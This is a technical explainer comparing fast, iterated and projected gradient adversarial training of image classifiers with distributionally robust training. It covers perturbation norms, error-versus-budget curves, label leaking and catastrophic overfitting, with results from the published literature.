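# Fast, iterated and projected gradient adversarial training compared with distributionally robust training

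## Adversarial perturbations and how their size is measured

Adversarial training is a family of methods for making image classifiers harder to fool. Small, carefully chosen changes to an image's pixels can make an ordinary classifier mislabel an image it had labeled correctly, even though the image looks the same to a person. Adversarial training produces such altered images during training and fits the classifier to them. Three common versions use a gradient to search for the alteration. The fast gradient method (FGM) takes one step, the iterated fast gradient method (IFGM) takes several, and the projected gradient method (PGM) takes several and pulls each one back inside a fixed limit. In *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, Sinha, Namkoong and colleagues (2017) introduced a fourth version, WRM, which replaces the fixed limit on each image with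 a penalty for moving it. They reported that WRM matched or beat the other three against perturbations too small to notice. Whether a perturbation counts as small depends on how its size is measured, and there is more than one sensible measure.

### The classifier and its two gradients

MNIST is a standard collection of grayscale images of handwritten digits. Each image $x$ is a list of 28 × 28 = 784 pixel values between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and its label $y$ is the digit it shows. A classifier is a function that turns this list into ten scores, one per digit, and predicts the digit with the highest score. In a neural network, this function has many adjustable numbers called weights, which we write together as $\theta$.

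The loss $\ell(\theta; x, y)$ measures how badly the scores fit the label. The usual recipe converts the ten scores into probabilities and takes minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct digit. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, a probability of one half gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. Ordinary training looks for the weights with the smallest average loss over the $n$ training images:

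$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

This is empirical risk minimization (ERM), the baseline for everything that follows, in which training does not account for an attacker. The computer calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is a list of slopes, one for each weight. It then changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss.

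An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the same loss, using the gradient with respect to the input. This gradient has 784 entries, one per pixel, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. A single entry may be tiny, but the attacker can change every pixel in whichever direction raises the loss. If a typical slope were 0.1 in size and stayed the same over the whole move, changing every pixel by 0.1 in this way would raise the loss by about 784 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 7.8, which is enough to make a model confidently wrong about an image it had confidently classified correctly.

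### What the attacker may do

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input designed to force a machine learning system into an erroneous output. Under this definition alone, no classifier is safe, since an attacker without restrictions could replace a picture of a 3 with a picture of an 8. The definition therefore needs a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the defense, and point out that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

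In the comparisons of FGM, IFGM, PGM and WRM, the attacker usually wants any wrong label, not a particular one. The attacks are white-box, meaning that the attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its weights, and can therefore compute the gradient with respect to the input. This assumption follows Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule in security that a defense should not depend on keeping its design secret. It also makes the test more informative, because a classifier that truly withstands a white-box attacker also withstands a less informed one, but the reverse does not hold.

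The perturbation $\delta$ is the list of 784 changes that the attacker adds to the image. The attacker may use any $\delta$ whose size is at most $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget, provided the pixels stay between 0 and 1. The budget is meant to be small enough that no allowed perturbation changes the true label. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues include this condition in their definition of a perturbation set in *RobustBench*, but no formula guarantees it, and whether a budget meets it depends on the images. Carlini and colleagues note that people can often still read an MNIST digit after noise of up to 0.3 per pixel, while noise of 0.2 makes most images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes, completely unrecognizable.

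With a budget in place, the aim of adversarial training is easy to write down. Training should minimize the average of the worst loss that the attacker can cause on each image:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} \; \ell(\theta; x_i+\delta_i, y_i).$$

No known method efficiently finds the exact inner maximum for neural networks in general. FGM, IFGM and PGM are three ways to approximate it.

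Limiting an attacker to small changes in pixel values is artificial, as most people who do it agree. A real attacker might rotate the image or put a sticker on the object. Lecture notes from MIT mention another option, allowing any image that triggers similar activity in a hidden layer of a reference network. Carlini and colleagues defend the simple limit because it is precise enough to test. They also argue that a classifier that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic threats, although success under it does not guarantee success under those threats.

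### Two norms

A norm is a rule for turning the list of 784 changes into a single size. Two of them matter here:

$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\delta_1^2+\delta_2^2+\dots+\delta_{784}^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_j|\delta_j|.$$

The first is the Euclidean norm, ordinary straight-line length. The second is the infinity norm, the largest change to any single pixel.

For an image with two pixels, a Euclidean budget of 0.1 allows a disc of radius 0.1 around the original image, and an infinity-norm budget of 0.1 allows a square that extends 0.1 in each direction. The disc fits inside the square and touches its sides, and the square's corners are only √2 times as far from the center as the disc's edge. In 784 dimensions, the disc becomes a ball and the square becomes a cube, whose corners are √784 = 28 times as far from the center as the ball's surface.

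Suppose an attacker changes all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.1. The perturbation has an infinity norm of 0.1 and a Euclidean norm of √(784 × 0.01) = 2.8. If the attacker instead changes one pixel by 0.9 and leaves the rest alone, both norms are 0.9. The second perturbation is nine times the size of the first by the infinity norm, but about a third of the size by the Euclidean norm.

For any perturbation of an MNIST image,

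$$\|\delta\|_\infty \;\le\; \|\delta\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{784}\,\|\delta\|_\infty = 28\,\|\delta\|_\infty.$$

The left inequality is an equality when only one pixel changes, and the right one is an equality when every pixel changes by the same amount. A budget in one norm therefore corresponds to a range in the other, and the ends of that range differ by a factor of 28.

The two limits also allow different attacks. Under the infinity norm, changing one pixel does not reduce how much the others can change, so the attacker might as well change them all. Under the Euclidean norm, the pixels share one limit. With a limit of 2.8, an attacker can change every pixel by 0.1 or turn seven pixels from fully black to fully white (√7 is about 2.65), but cannot do both.

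Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, measured how far apart images of different classes lie. Among 10,000 MNIST images, the closest pair with different labels was 0.88 apart in the infinity norm and 3.03 apart in the Euclidean norm. Researchers often test MNIST classifiers at an infinity-norm budget of 0.3, about a third of 0.88. Yet a perturbation within that budget can have a Euclidean length of 28 × 0.3 = 8.4, far more than 3.03. The longer perturbation produces a speckled version of the same digit, while the shorter one leads to a different digit. Whether a perturbation of size 0.3 or 3 is large therefore depends on the norm and the data.

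### Error against budget

Every test image has some nearest point at which the classifier gives a wrong answer. If the classifier already mislabels the image, that distance is zero. Now choose a budget and count the share of test images whose distance is no greater. That share is the error under attack, and plotting it for every budget gives the error-versus-budget curve. Risse and colleagues write it as

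$$R(\varepsilon)=P\big(\text{there is an } x' \text{ with } d(x,x')\le\varepsilon \text{ and } f(x')\ne y\big),$$

where $f$ is the classifier and $d$ is the distance in the chosen norm. Some authors plot the accuracy that remains, which is the same curve upside down.

The curve starts at the ordinary test error, because a budget of zero means no attack. It cannot fall as the budget grows, since a larger budget contains every perturbation that a smaller one allows. It is steep at distances where many images have their nearest misclassified perturbation and flat where few do. The error must be high at large budgets. Carlini and colleagues point out that at an infinity-norm budget of 0.5 no classifier can do better than guessing, because the attacker can turn every picture into the same solid gray. They recommend extending the axis until the attack succeeds on every image, and suspecting a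 faulty attack if it never does.

A measured curve of error against perturbation budget calls for suspicion because computing the true curve exactly is NP-hard, even for networks with a single layer, as Croce and colleagues note. Researchers instead run an attack and count how often it succeeds. If the attack finds a mistake at distance 0.2, the nearest mistake is at most 0.2 away. If it finds none, a mistake may still exist. The measured error is therefore at or below the true error at every budget, and a better attack can only raise the measured error.

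Researchers can draw the curve of accuracy against perturbation size with either of two kinds of attack. One finds the smallest perturbation that works on each image, and sorting those distances gives the whole curve. The other tries to maximize the model's error within a fixed budget, so the researcher has to run it again for each point on the axis. Sinha and colleagues used the second kind, as did *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which kept the number of attack steps the same at every budget and found that accuracy under iterative attacks fell to zero as the budget grew. According to Carlini and colleagues, however, an attack needs more steps as the budget grows. Unless the steps also get longer, an attack with a fixed number of them becomes relatively weaker at larger budgets, and the curve may overstate the model's robustness there.

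Two classifiers' curves can cross, as a small example from Risse and colleagues shows. Both classifiers label a toy data set perfectly, but one has a smooth boundary between the classes and the other a squiggly one. At a certain budget $\varepsilon$, one classifier has no errors and the other is wrong on half the points. At $2\varepsilon$, the first is wrong on every point and the second is still wrong on half, so neither is more robust in general. This happens because all the points are a middling distance from the first classifier's boundary, while half are very close to the second's and half are far from it. Risse and colleagues also prove that for any two finite lists of budgets with no budget in common, there are a data distribution and two classifiers such that one has the lower error at every budget on the first list and the other has the lower error at every budget on the second.

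Trained networks do it too. Risse and colleagues measured the error of five CIFAR-10 classifiers at three infinity-norm budgets, all within the range that published papers use:

| Training method | Error at 1/255 | Error at 4/255 | Error at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.60 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial training with PGM | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Training on a provable bound on the loss | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
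| Wide-margin training combined with adversarial training | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Wide-margin training for several norms at once | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

PGM is the best of the four robust methods at the smallest budget and, by a single point, the worst at the largest. Part of this change in ranking probably arises because the classifiers were not all trained against the same threat model. Training for a particular budget can also change the shape of an error curve. On MNIST, Risse and colleagues found a classifier whose error curve changes slope at about 0.1, the budget used to train it. They suggest that this may be a kind of overfitting, in which training pushes the decision boundary only just past that distance.

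Single-budget comparisons are nonetheless common. Of 22 papers on adversarial robustness that Risse and colleagues collected from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 gave results for only one budget. The RobustBench leaderboard of Croce and colleagues ranks CIFAR-10 classifiers at 8/255 in the infinity norm and at 0.5 in the Euclidean norm. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) checked how such rankings change at other budgets. At the Euclidean budget of 0.5, a classifier trained against infinity-norm attacks had an error of 29.7%, and one trained against three norms at once had 41.1%, but their order reverses at larger budgets. Under the Euclidean norm, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers moved by at least five places somewhere in the range of budgets. A difference of a fraction of a percentage point can change a classifier's rank, however, and in the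 infinity norm only one pair crossed beyond the standard budget. Crossings are still common enough that a comparison should show the whole curve of error against budget, as Sinha and colleagues did.

### Reading the scaled axes

The horizontal axis of the curves by Sinha and colleagues shows the budget divided by the average norm of a training image, rather than the budget in pixel units. For MNIST, this average is 9.21 in the Euclidean norm and 1.00 in the infinity norm. The infinity norm average is 1.00 because nearly every digit contains at least one fully white pixel. A value of 0.1 on the Euclidean axis means a perturbation whose norm is one tenth of the average image norm.

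The axis has a tick every 0.05. On the Euclidean plot, one tick is 0.05 × 9.21 = 0.46 in pixel units. A perturbation of that size can change one pixel by 0.46, or all 784 pixels by 0.46 / 28 = 0.016 each, which is about 4 of the 255 steps between black and white in an ordinary image file. On the infinity-norm plot, one tick is 0.05 × 1.00 = 0.05, so every pixel can change by about 13 of those steps.

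| Axis label | Euclidean plot: length allowed | Same length spread over all pixels | Infinity-norm plot: change allowed per pixel | Greatest Euclidean length this permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.016 | 0.05 | 1.4 |
| 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.033 | 0.10 | 2.8 |
| 0.20 | 1.84 | 0.066 | 0.20 | 5.6 |

Attacks with the same label on the two plots are thus not equally strong. At 0.10, the infinity-norm attacker can move the image three times as far in Euclidean distance as the Euclidean attacker can, but it can change each pixel by at most 0.10, while the Euclidean attacker can change a single pixel by 0.92. A method with 5% error at 0.10 on one plot and 20% at 0.10 on the other is therefore not four times better against the first kind of attack in any useful sense.

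The main MNIST plots extend to perturbations of 0.25 in the Euclidean norm, or 2.3 in pixel units, and 0.20 in the infinity norm. The closest digits of different classes are 3.03 apart in the Euclidean norm and 0.88 apart in the infinity norm, so the attacker cannot turn one of those digits into another anywhere on these plots. A classifier still cannot be perfect at the largest Euclidean perturbations, because the point halfway between the closest pair is 1.52 from each digit, within the attacker's reach, and any label the classifier gives that point will be wrong for at least one of them. This affects very few images and barely changes the curves.

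The vertical axis is logarithmic and runs from 1% to 100% error. Equal heights represent equal ratios, so the step from 1% to 2% looks as tall as the step from 50% to 100%. On MNIST's 10,000 test images, the first step is 100 images and the second is 5,000. A wide gap near the bottom of such a plot can represent a difference of a few dozen images.

An attack gives only a lower bound on a classifier's true error. Suppose that at some budget an attack fools one classifier on 5% of the test images and another on 20%. Their true errors on those images are at least 5% and 20%, but the first could be 50% if the attack happened to work badly on that classifier. Ruling that out takes a certificate, a proved upper bound on the loss over every allowed perturbation, and most published curves come without one. Without a certificate, a lower curve for one method shows that this attack found fewer of its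 classifiers' mistakes at these budgets, but those classifiers may not be harder to fool.

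## Training on fast, iterated and projected gradient perturbations

FGM, IFGM and PGM can all miss the worst perturbation within the budget. IFGM and PGM are less likely to miss it because they recompute the gradient after every step, which lets them account for curvature in the loss. In testing, a poor search only makes a classifier look more robust than it is. In training, it can do more harm because the weights adapt to the search. A network can lower its training loss by resisting every allowed perturbation, but also by changing so that this particular search fails.

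### One step

Close to an image $x$, the loss is roughly a straight-line function of the perturbation:

$$\ell(\theta; x+\delta, y)\;\approx\;\ell(\theta; x, y)+g\cdot\delta,\qquad g=\nabla_x \ell(\theta; x, y),$$

where $g\cdot\delta$ is the sum of each pixel's slope times its change. The attacker cannot alter the first term, so the problem is to make $g\cdot\delta$ as large as the budget allows.

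Under the Euclidean norm, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $g\cdot\delta\le\|g\|_2\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon\|g\|_2$. Both inequalities become equalities only when $\delta$ points the same way as $g$ and uses the whole budget. Under the infinity norm, each pixel has its own limit, so the attacker can treat the pixels one at a time and push each by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. The two answers are

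$$\delta_{\text{Euclidean}}=\varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2},\qquad \delta_{\text{infinity}}=\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(g).$$

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the infinity-norm version as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Sinha and colleagues trained the FGM classifiers in their main experiments with the Euclidean version.

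Take an image with three pixels and the gradient (0.6, −0.2, 0.3), whose Euclidean norm is √0.49 = 0.7. With a budget of 0.1 in each norm, the steps are:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Predicted rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean step | 0.086 | −0.029 | 0.043 | 0.070 |
| Sign step | 0.100 | −0.100 | 0.100 | 0.110 |

The sign step raises the loss more here only because it is longer. Its Euclidean length is 0.1 × √3 = 0.173, and a Euclidean step of that length would raise the loss by 0.173 × 0.7 = 0.121. The sign step moves the second pixel, whose slope is only a third as steep as the first's, just as far as the first.

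For one simple classifier, the sign step finds the exact worst case. Logistic regression separates two classes, $y=1$ and $y=-1$, with a weighted sum of the pixels $w\cdot x+b$, and its loss is $\log(1+e^{-y(w\cdot x+b)})$. A perturbation within the budget can reduce $y(w\cdot x+b)$ by at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights, and the sign step achieves this reduction. The worst loss on an image is therefore

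$$\log\!\big(1+e^{\,\varepsilon\|w\|_1-y(w\cdot x+b)}\big),$$

and training can minimize it directly without any search. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST. It had an error of 1.6% on ordinary images and 99% after a sign step with a budget of 0.25.

A neural network's loss is a curved function of its input, so the straight-line prediction gets less accurate as the perturbation gets larger. The error grows roughly with the square of the perturbation's Euclidean length, so doubling the length makes the error about four times as large. One-step training therefore works better at small perturbation budgets than at large ones.

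### Several steps and a projection

PGM replaces the single long step with shorter ones. For each image, it works as follows:

1. Start with $\delta=0$, or with a random point inside the allowed region.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point $x+\delta$.
3. Move $\delta$ a distance $\alpha$ in the steepest direction, by adding $\alpha\operatorname{sign}(g)$ under the infinity norm or $\alpha g/\|g\|_2$ under the Euclidean norm.
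4. If $\delta$ is now outside the allowed region, replace it with the nearest point inside.
5. Repeat from the second step until $T$ steps are complete.

The replacement in the fourth step is the projection. For the infinity norm, it clips every entry of $\delta$ to the range from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$. For the Euclidean norm, it shrinks the whole perturbation by the factor $\varepsilon/\|\delta\|_2$. With either norm, the program usually also clips the pixels to the range from 0 to 1.

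Suppose the three-pixel attacker has an infinity-norm budget of 0.1 and takes three steps of 0.04. The first step gives (0.04, −0.04, 0.04). If the second pixel's slope has turned positive there, the second step gives (0.08, 0, 0.08), and a third step in the same direction gives (0.12, 0.04, 0.12). The projection clips this to (0.1, 0.04, 0.1). FGM would have stopped at (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), where the second pixel's perturbation has the wrong sign. Under a Euclidean budget of 0.1, the projection would instead multiply (0.12, 0.04, 0.12), which has length 0.174, by 0.57 to get (0.07, 0.02, 0.07).

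The allowed region must stay centered on the original image. If it moved with the perturbed image, an attacker could make the perturbation any size given enough steps. The PGM formula in Sinha and colleagues' paper centers the region on the current point, but the definition right after it uses the original image, which is surely what they meant.

The step size and the number of steps together determine how far the search can reach. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2018) used 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST for a budget of 0.3, and seven steps of 2/255 on CIFAR-10 for a budget of 8/255. In both cases the steps add up to more than the budget, so the search can reach the edge of the allowed region and then move along it. Sinha and colleagues used 15 steps for every iterative method, in training and in attacks.

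A random start lets repeated searches on the same image take different paths, and the attacker can keep the most harmful result. A 100-step attack on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST classifier reduced its accuracy to 91.8% from one starting point and 89.3% from 20. Mądry and colleagues used only one random start per image in training because each image gets a new start on every pass through the data.

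### The names overlap

IFGM is harder to define than the other two. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) describes an iterated FGSM that starts at the original image, changes each pixel by 1/255 per step, and clips the result to within $\varepsilon$ of the original. Under the infinity norm, clipping is projection, so this is PGM without a random start. Mądry and colleagues describe multi-step FGSM as "essentially projected gradient descent (PGD)", and many later papers don't distinguish between the two.

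Another way to iterate FGM is to take $T$ steps of size $\varepsilon/T$, starting from the original image. The steps can't add up to more than $\varepsilon$ in the chosen norm, so no projection is needed. This version differs from PGM because it reaches the edge of the region only if every step goes in the same direction.

| Method | Other names | Usual start | What keeps it within the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
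| FGM | FGSM, for the infinity norm | The original image | The length of its one step |
| IFGM | Basic iterative method, multi-step FGSM | The original image | Clipping, or steps that sum to the budget |
| PGM | PGD; PGD-7 means seven steps | A random point near the image | Projection |

Sinha and colleagues write out the update for PGM when they introduce the methods they compare, but describe IFGM only as the iterated variant of FGM. If their IFGM and PGM classifiers perform differently, the cause could be the step size or the starting point as easily as the projection.

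### The objective that all three approximate

Mądry and colleagues unify these methods by treating each as an attempt to find the inner maximum in the min-max objective of adversarial training. Their version of the objective averages over the distribution the images come from, which is approximated in practice by the training images. They credit three papers from 2015 with stating the min-max problem explicitly, but those papers mainly used a single step to approximate the inner maximum.

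Minimizing a maximum might seem to require knowing how the worst perturbation shifts as the weights change. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimization, removes the need. If $\mathcal S$ is the set of allowed perturbations and $\delta^*$ is the only one that attains the maximum, then

$$\nabla_\theta \max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}\ell(\theta; x+\delta, y)=\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta; x+\delta^*, y),$$

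with $\delta^*$ held fixed on the right. Training can therefore find a bad perturbation, add it to the image, and update the weights as if the result were an ordinary training image. FGM, IFGM and PGM training differ only in what they use in place of $\delta^*$.

The theorem does not strictly cover neural networks. It assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum, but common networks are not smooth everywhere and the search is only approximate. Mądry and colleagues therefore defend PGM with experiments. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10. The runs ended at many different points, but the final losses for each image were close together, with no outliers. The researchers conjecture that no attack using only gradients will find much worse perturbations than PGM does. They concede that isolated maxima with much higher loss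 might exist where gradient methods do not find them.

That evidence supports PGM with a fair number of steps but does not extend to FGM. The loss at any perturbation a search finds is at most the true maximum, so training on that perturbation reduces a lower bound on the maximum. This helps only if the bound stays close to the maximum as the weights change.

### What the extra steps cost

Ordinary training makes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network for each batch of images. Every attack step adds another pair. With $k$ steps, adversarial training therefore costs about $k+1$ times as much as ordinary training:

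| Training | Gradient computations per batch |
|---|---|
| ERM | 1 |
| FGM | 2 |
| IFGM or PGM, 7 steps | 8 |
| IFGM or PGM, 15 steps | 16 |
| IFGM or PGM, 40 steps | 41 |

Measured times agree with this count. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) timed one pass through the CIFAR-10 training set at 25 seconds with a one-step attack and 105 seconds with seven steps, a ratio of 4.1 where the count predicts 4. They also ran Mądry and colleagues' original CIFAR-10 code on their own hardware and estimated that full training would take 4,966 minutes, or about 83 hours. Researchers keep returning to one-step training, despite its poor record, because it saves so much time.

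### Training on a weak attack and testing on a strong one

Goodfellow and colleagues reported the first encouraging result for FGM training. On MNIST, they trained a network on an equal mix of the loss on ordinary images and the loss on images perturbed by a sign step of 0.25. The error under that attack fell to 17.9%, from 89.4% for a network with ordinary training. Networks trained on images with random noise of the same size per pixel still had errors of 86% to 90% under the attack. But they also used FGM as the test attack, so the experiment could not show whether the network resisted other perturbations within the same budget.

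Kurakin and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in a thousand classes. They perturbed half the images in each batch of 32 with a one-step attack that pushed each image toward the class the network considered least likely, using budgets of up to 16/255. This training raised accuracy under the same attack at 16/255 from 29.5% to 73.9%, close to the 77.6% on ordinary images. Accuracy rose only from 0.7% to 1.5% against the iterated version of the attack, and fell slightly, from 25.9% to 23.2%, against iterated FGSM. They saw no benefit from training on iterated attacks, possibly because their networks were too small.

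When they used FGSM for both training and testing, the network classified 76.6% of ordinary images correctly, but 88.7% of images perturbed by FGSM at 8/255. They called this higher accuracy on perturbed images label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute its perturbation, and its single step leaves a simple, predictable pattern in the image. A network that sees enough of these patterns can learn to recognize the label from them. The effect disappeared when the attack did not use the true label, and also when it took several steps, presumably because multi-step perturbations are more varied. Goodfellow and colleagues' MNIST classifier also showed label leaking, though on only 79 of 10,000 test images at a budget of 0.3.

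Label leaking makes accuracy under FGSM unreliable as a measure of robustness for a network trained on FGSM. Mądry and colleagues showed how unreliable. They trained the same wide CIFAR-10 network in three ways and attacked each with a budget of 8/255:

| Training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under 20-step PGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
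| PGM, 7 steps | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The FGSM-trained network is nearly perfect under FGSM but gets every image wrong under PGM, which is worse than with ordinary training. The same pattern appeared on MNIST at a budget of 0.3, where an FGSM-trained network had 99.9% accuracy under FGSM and 0.0% under 40-step PGM. A PGM-trained network kept 89.3% under the strongest attack tested.

Training on PGM does protect against FGSM. The PGM-trained network did better under FGSM than under PGM, as one would expect, since PGM is the stronger attack. However, some of Mądry and colleagues' smallest networks learned nothing from PGM training and gave every image the same label, although they could learn to classify well with ordinary training.

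### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues found that FGM training at large budgets, which these results had made look useless, often works well for a while and then fails abruptly. Within a few passes through the data, sometimes just one, accuracy under PGM drops to zero while accuracy under the training attack stays high or jumps. They called this catastrophic overfitting because the network has fitted only the one-step attack. They suggest that it may explain the earlier failures of FGM training, which researchers had mostly measured only at the end of training.

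Their main remedy is a random start. Before the gradient step, they add uniform random noise within the budget, and after the step they clip the result. These are their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, with accuracy measured under a 50-step PGM attack from ten starting points:

| Training | Ordinary images | Under PGM |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the original image | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.1% | 38.9% |
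| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| PGM, 7 steps | 82.5% | 50.7% |

Wong and colleagues conclude that one-step training with a random start is as effective as PGM training. Their best one-step classifier does match the 45.8% robust accuracy that Mądry and colleagues had published for PGM training, but their own seven-step PGM classifier, trained with the same modern speedups, scored 4.6 points higher. The one-step classifier took 12 minutes to train and the PGM classifier took 69, so the time saved may still be worth the lower accuracy.

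On MNIST, the gap was smaller. At a budget of 0.3, one-step training with a random start left 88.8% accuracy under PGM, against 89.9% for 40-step PGM training. At a budget of 0.1, a complete solver for small networks gave the exact accuracy over all allowed perturbations. It was 96.8% for the one-step network and 96.7% for the PGM network, which confirmed that the one-step network was robust at that budget. But the details of the random start matter a great deal. An earlier version, with a more restricted start and a half-size step, averaged 35% accuracy over ten training runs with a standard deviation of 36 points, so whether a run produced a robust network was mostly a matter of chance.

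Wong and colleagues thought the random start helped by adding variety. A sign step from the original image always moves each pixel by exactly $\varepsilon$, unless its slope is zero, so the network is never trained on smaller changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tested this idea in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* by forcing the perturbations from ten-step PGM to the same extremes. The resulting classifiers had 50.6% accuracy under attack, compared with 50.5% for those trained with standard PGM, so the random start evidently did not help by adding variety.

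They argue instead that the random start makes the perturbation shorter. After clipping, a start drawn uniformly from the allowed region followed by a step of $\alpha$ has an average Euclidean length of at most

$$\sqrt d\,\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}},$$

where $d$ is the number of pixel values. With Wong and colleagues' recommended step of $1.25\varepsilon$, this comes to $0.89\,\varepsilon\sqrt d$, compared with $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ for plain FGSM. At a budget of 8/255, it is like taking a plain step of about 7/255. So Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with a plain step of 7/255 and no randomness. With early stopping, accuracy under attack was 45.4%, against 45.6% with the random start and 36.4% with the plain step of 8/255. The shorter step stays where the straight-line approximation is better.

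If so, a random start should only delay the problem, which is what happened on CIFAR-10. The random start raised the largest budget at which one-step training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under attack was 0%.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also measured what happens during the collapse. They compared the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point nearby, using the cosine of the angle between them:

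$$\cos\big(\nabla_x\ell(\theta;x,y),\;\nabla_x\ell(\theta;x+\eta,y)\big).$$

A cosine of 1 everywhere in the region means that the gradient direction never changes, so one step finds the worst perturbation. A cosine near 0 means that the gradient at the image gives almost no information about the loss a short distance away. In one run, around the 23rd pass through the data, the average cosine fell from 0.95 to 0.05. At the same time, accuracy under PGM fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, and accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. The network's loss surface had become so sharply curved that the one-step search no longer found harmful perturbations, which is a form of gradient masking.

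They reproduced the collapse in a network with a single layer of four filters, where they could see the cause. One filter had turned into an edge detector that strongly amplifies fine noise. Setting its weights to zero brought the cosine back from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not find any such filter.

Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss that grows as the cosine falls. With it, one-step training did not collapse at any budget they tried, up to 32/255. The penalty requires computing the gradient of a gradient, which made training take about three times as long as plain FGSM. GradAlign therefore needs roughly six times the computation of ordinary training, compared with eleven times for ten-step PGM, which removes much of the saving from using one step.

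Two-step PGM also collapsed in their experiments, though at larger budgets than FGSM, so adding steps does not always prevent collapse. The number of steps needed depends on how much the loss curves within the budget. One step is enough at small budgets, and all the methods they compared had nearly the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 up to 6/255. An experiment at small budgets should therefore find little difference between FGM, IFGM and PGM, but this would not show that they perform equally well at larger budgets.

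Almost all of this evidence concerns the infinity norm, while Sinha and colleagues mainly trained with the Euclidean norm. Kurakin and colleagues tried Euclidean FGM as one of their one-step methods for training on ImageNet, but it gave little protection, with 22.5% accuracy under a one-step infinity-norm attack at 16/255. However, their formula limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation to 16 gray levels. Spread evenly over a color image of 299 by 299 pixels, the usual input size for their network, that is about 0.03 of a gray level per value. Training on such small perturbations could hardly have made the network resist changes of 16 levels everywhere, so the trial is weak evidence about Euclidean FGM at a reasonable perturbation size.

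### One-step training in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still disagree about why the collapse happens. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) links it to the network forgetting features that several classes share. The paper also distinguishes the collapse from robust overfitting, a slower decline in accuracy under attack. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the one-step perturbation to a backdoor trigger, a pattern planted in training images so that a network learns to associate it with a label. Kurakin and colleagues gave a similar account of label leaking a decade earlier.

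In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) repeated plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 and saved the network's weights every 25 batches. The collapse in robustness took about 75 batches, roughly a fifth of one pass through the data. Pan also kept a running average of the weights over recent training, and the network with these averaged weights stayed robust throughout. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by no more than 7.5%, but removed 69% to 77% of the accuracy under ten-step PGM. The training loss therefore did little to push the weights back.

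Pan also found that a weak iterated attack can miss the collapse. Under a three-step attack with steps of 2/255, measured accuracy rose to 86% while ten-step PGM was defeating the network. Three such steps can move at most 6/255, which is short of the 8/255 budget. A short attack used to detect collapse during training, like the five-step attack Wong and colleagues used, should be checked to ensure it can reach the edge of the budget.

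*SORA* (2026) groups the many existing remedies by strategy, including random starts and step sizes that adapt during training. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compares more than twenty methods using the same network, training schedule and data. Some of its CIFAR-10 results, averaged over three runs, are below. AutoAttack is a standard set of strong attacks, and NuAT is a one-step method that penalizes differences between the network's outputs on ordinary and perturbed images.

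| Training | Ordinary images | Under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.2% | 37.3% | 33 min |
| FGSM with a random start | 77.7% | 43.1% | 32 min |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 79.4% | 48.0% | 94 min |
| NuAT | 81.0% | 50.1% | 49 min |
| PGM | 85.4% | 44.3% | 116 min |
| PGM with weight averaging | 82.4% | 50.5% | 117 min |

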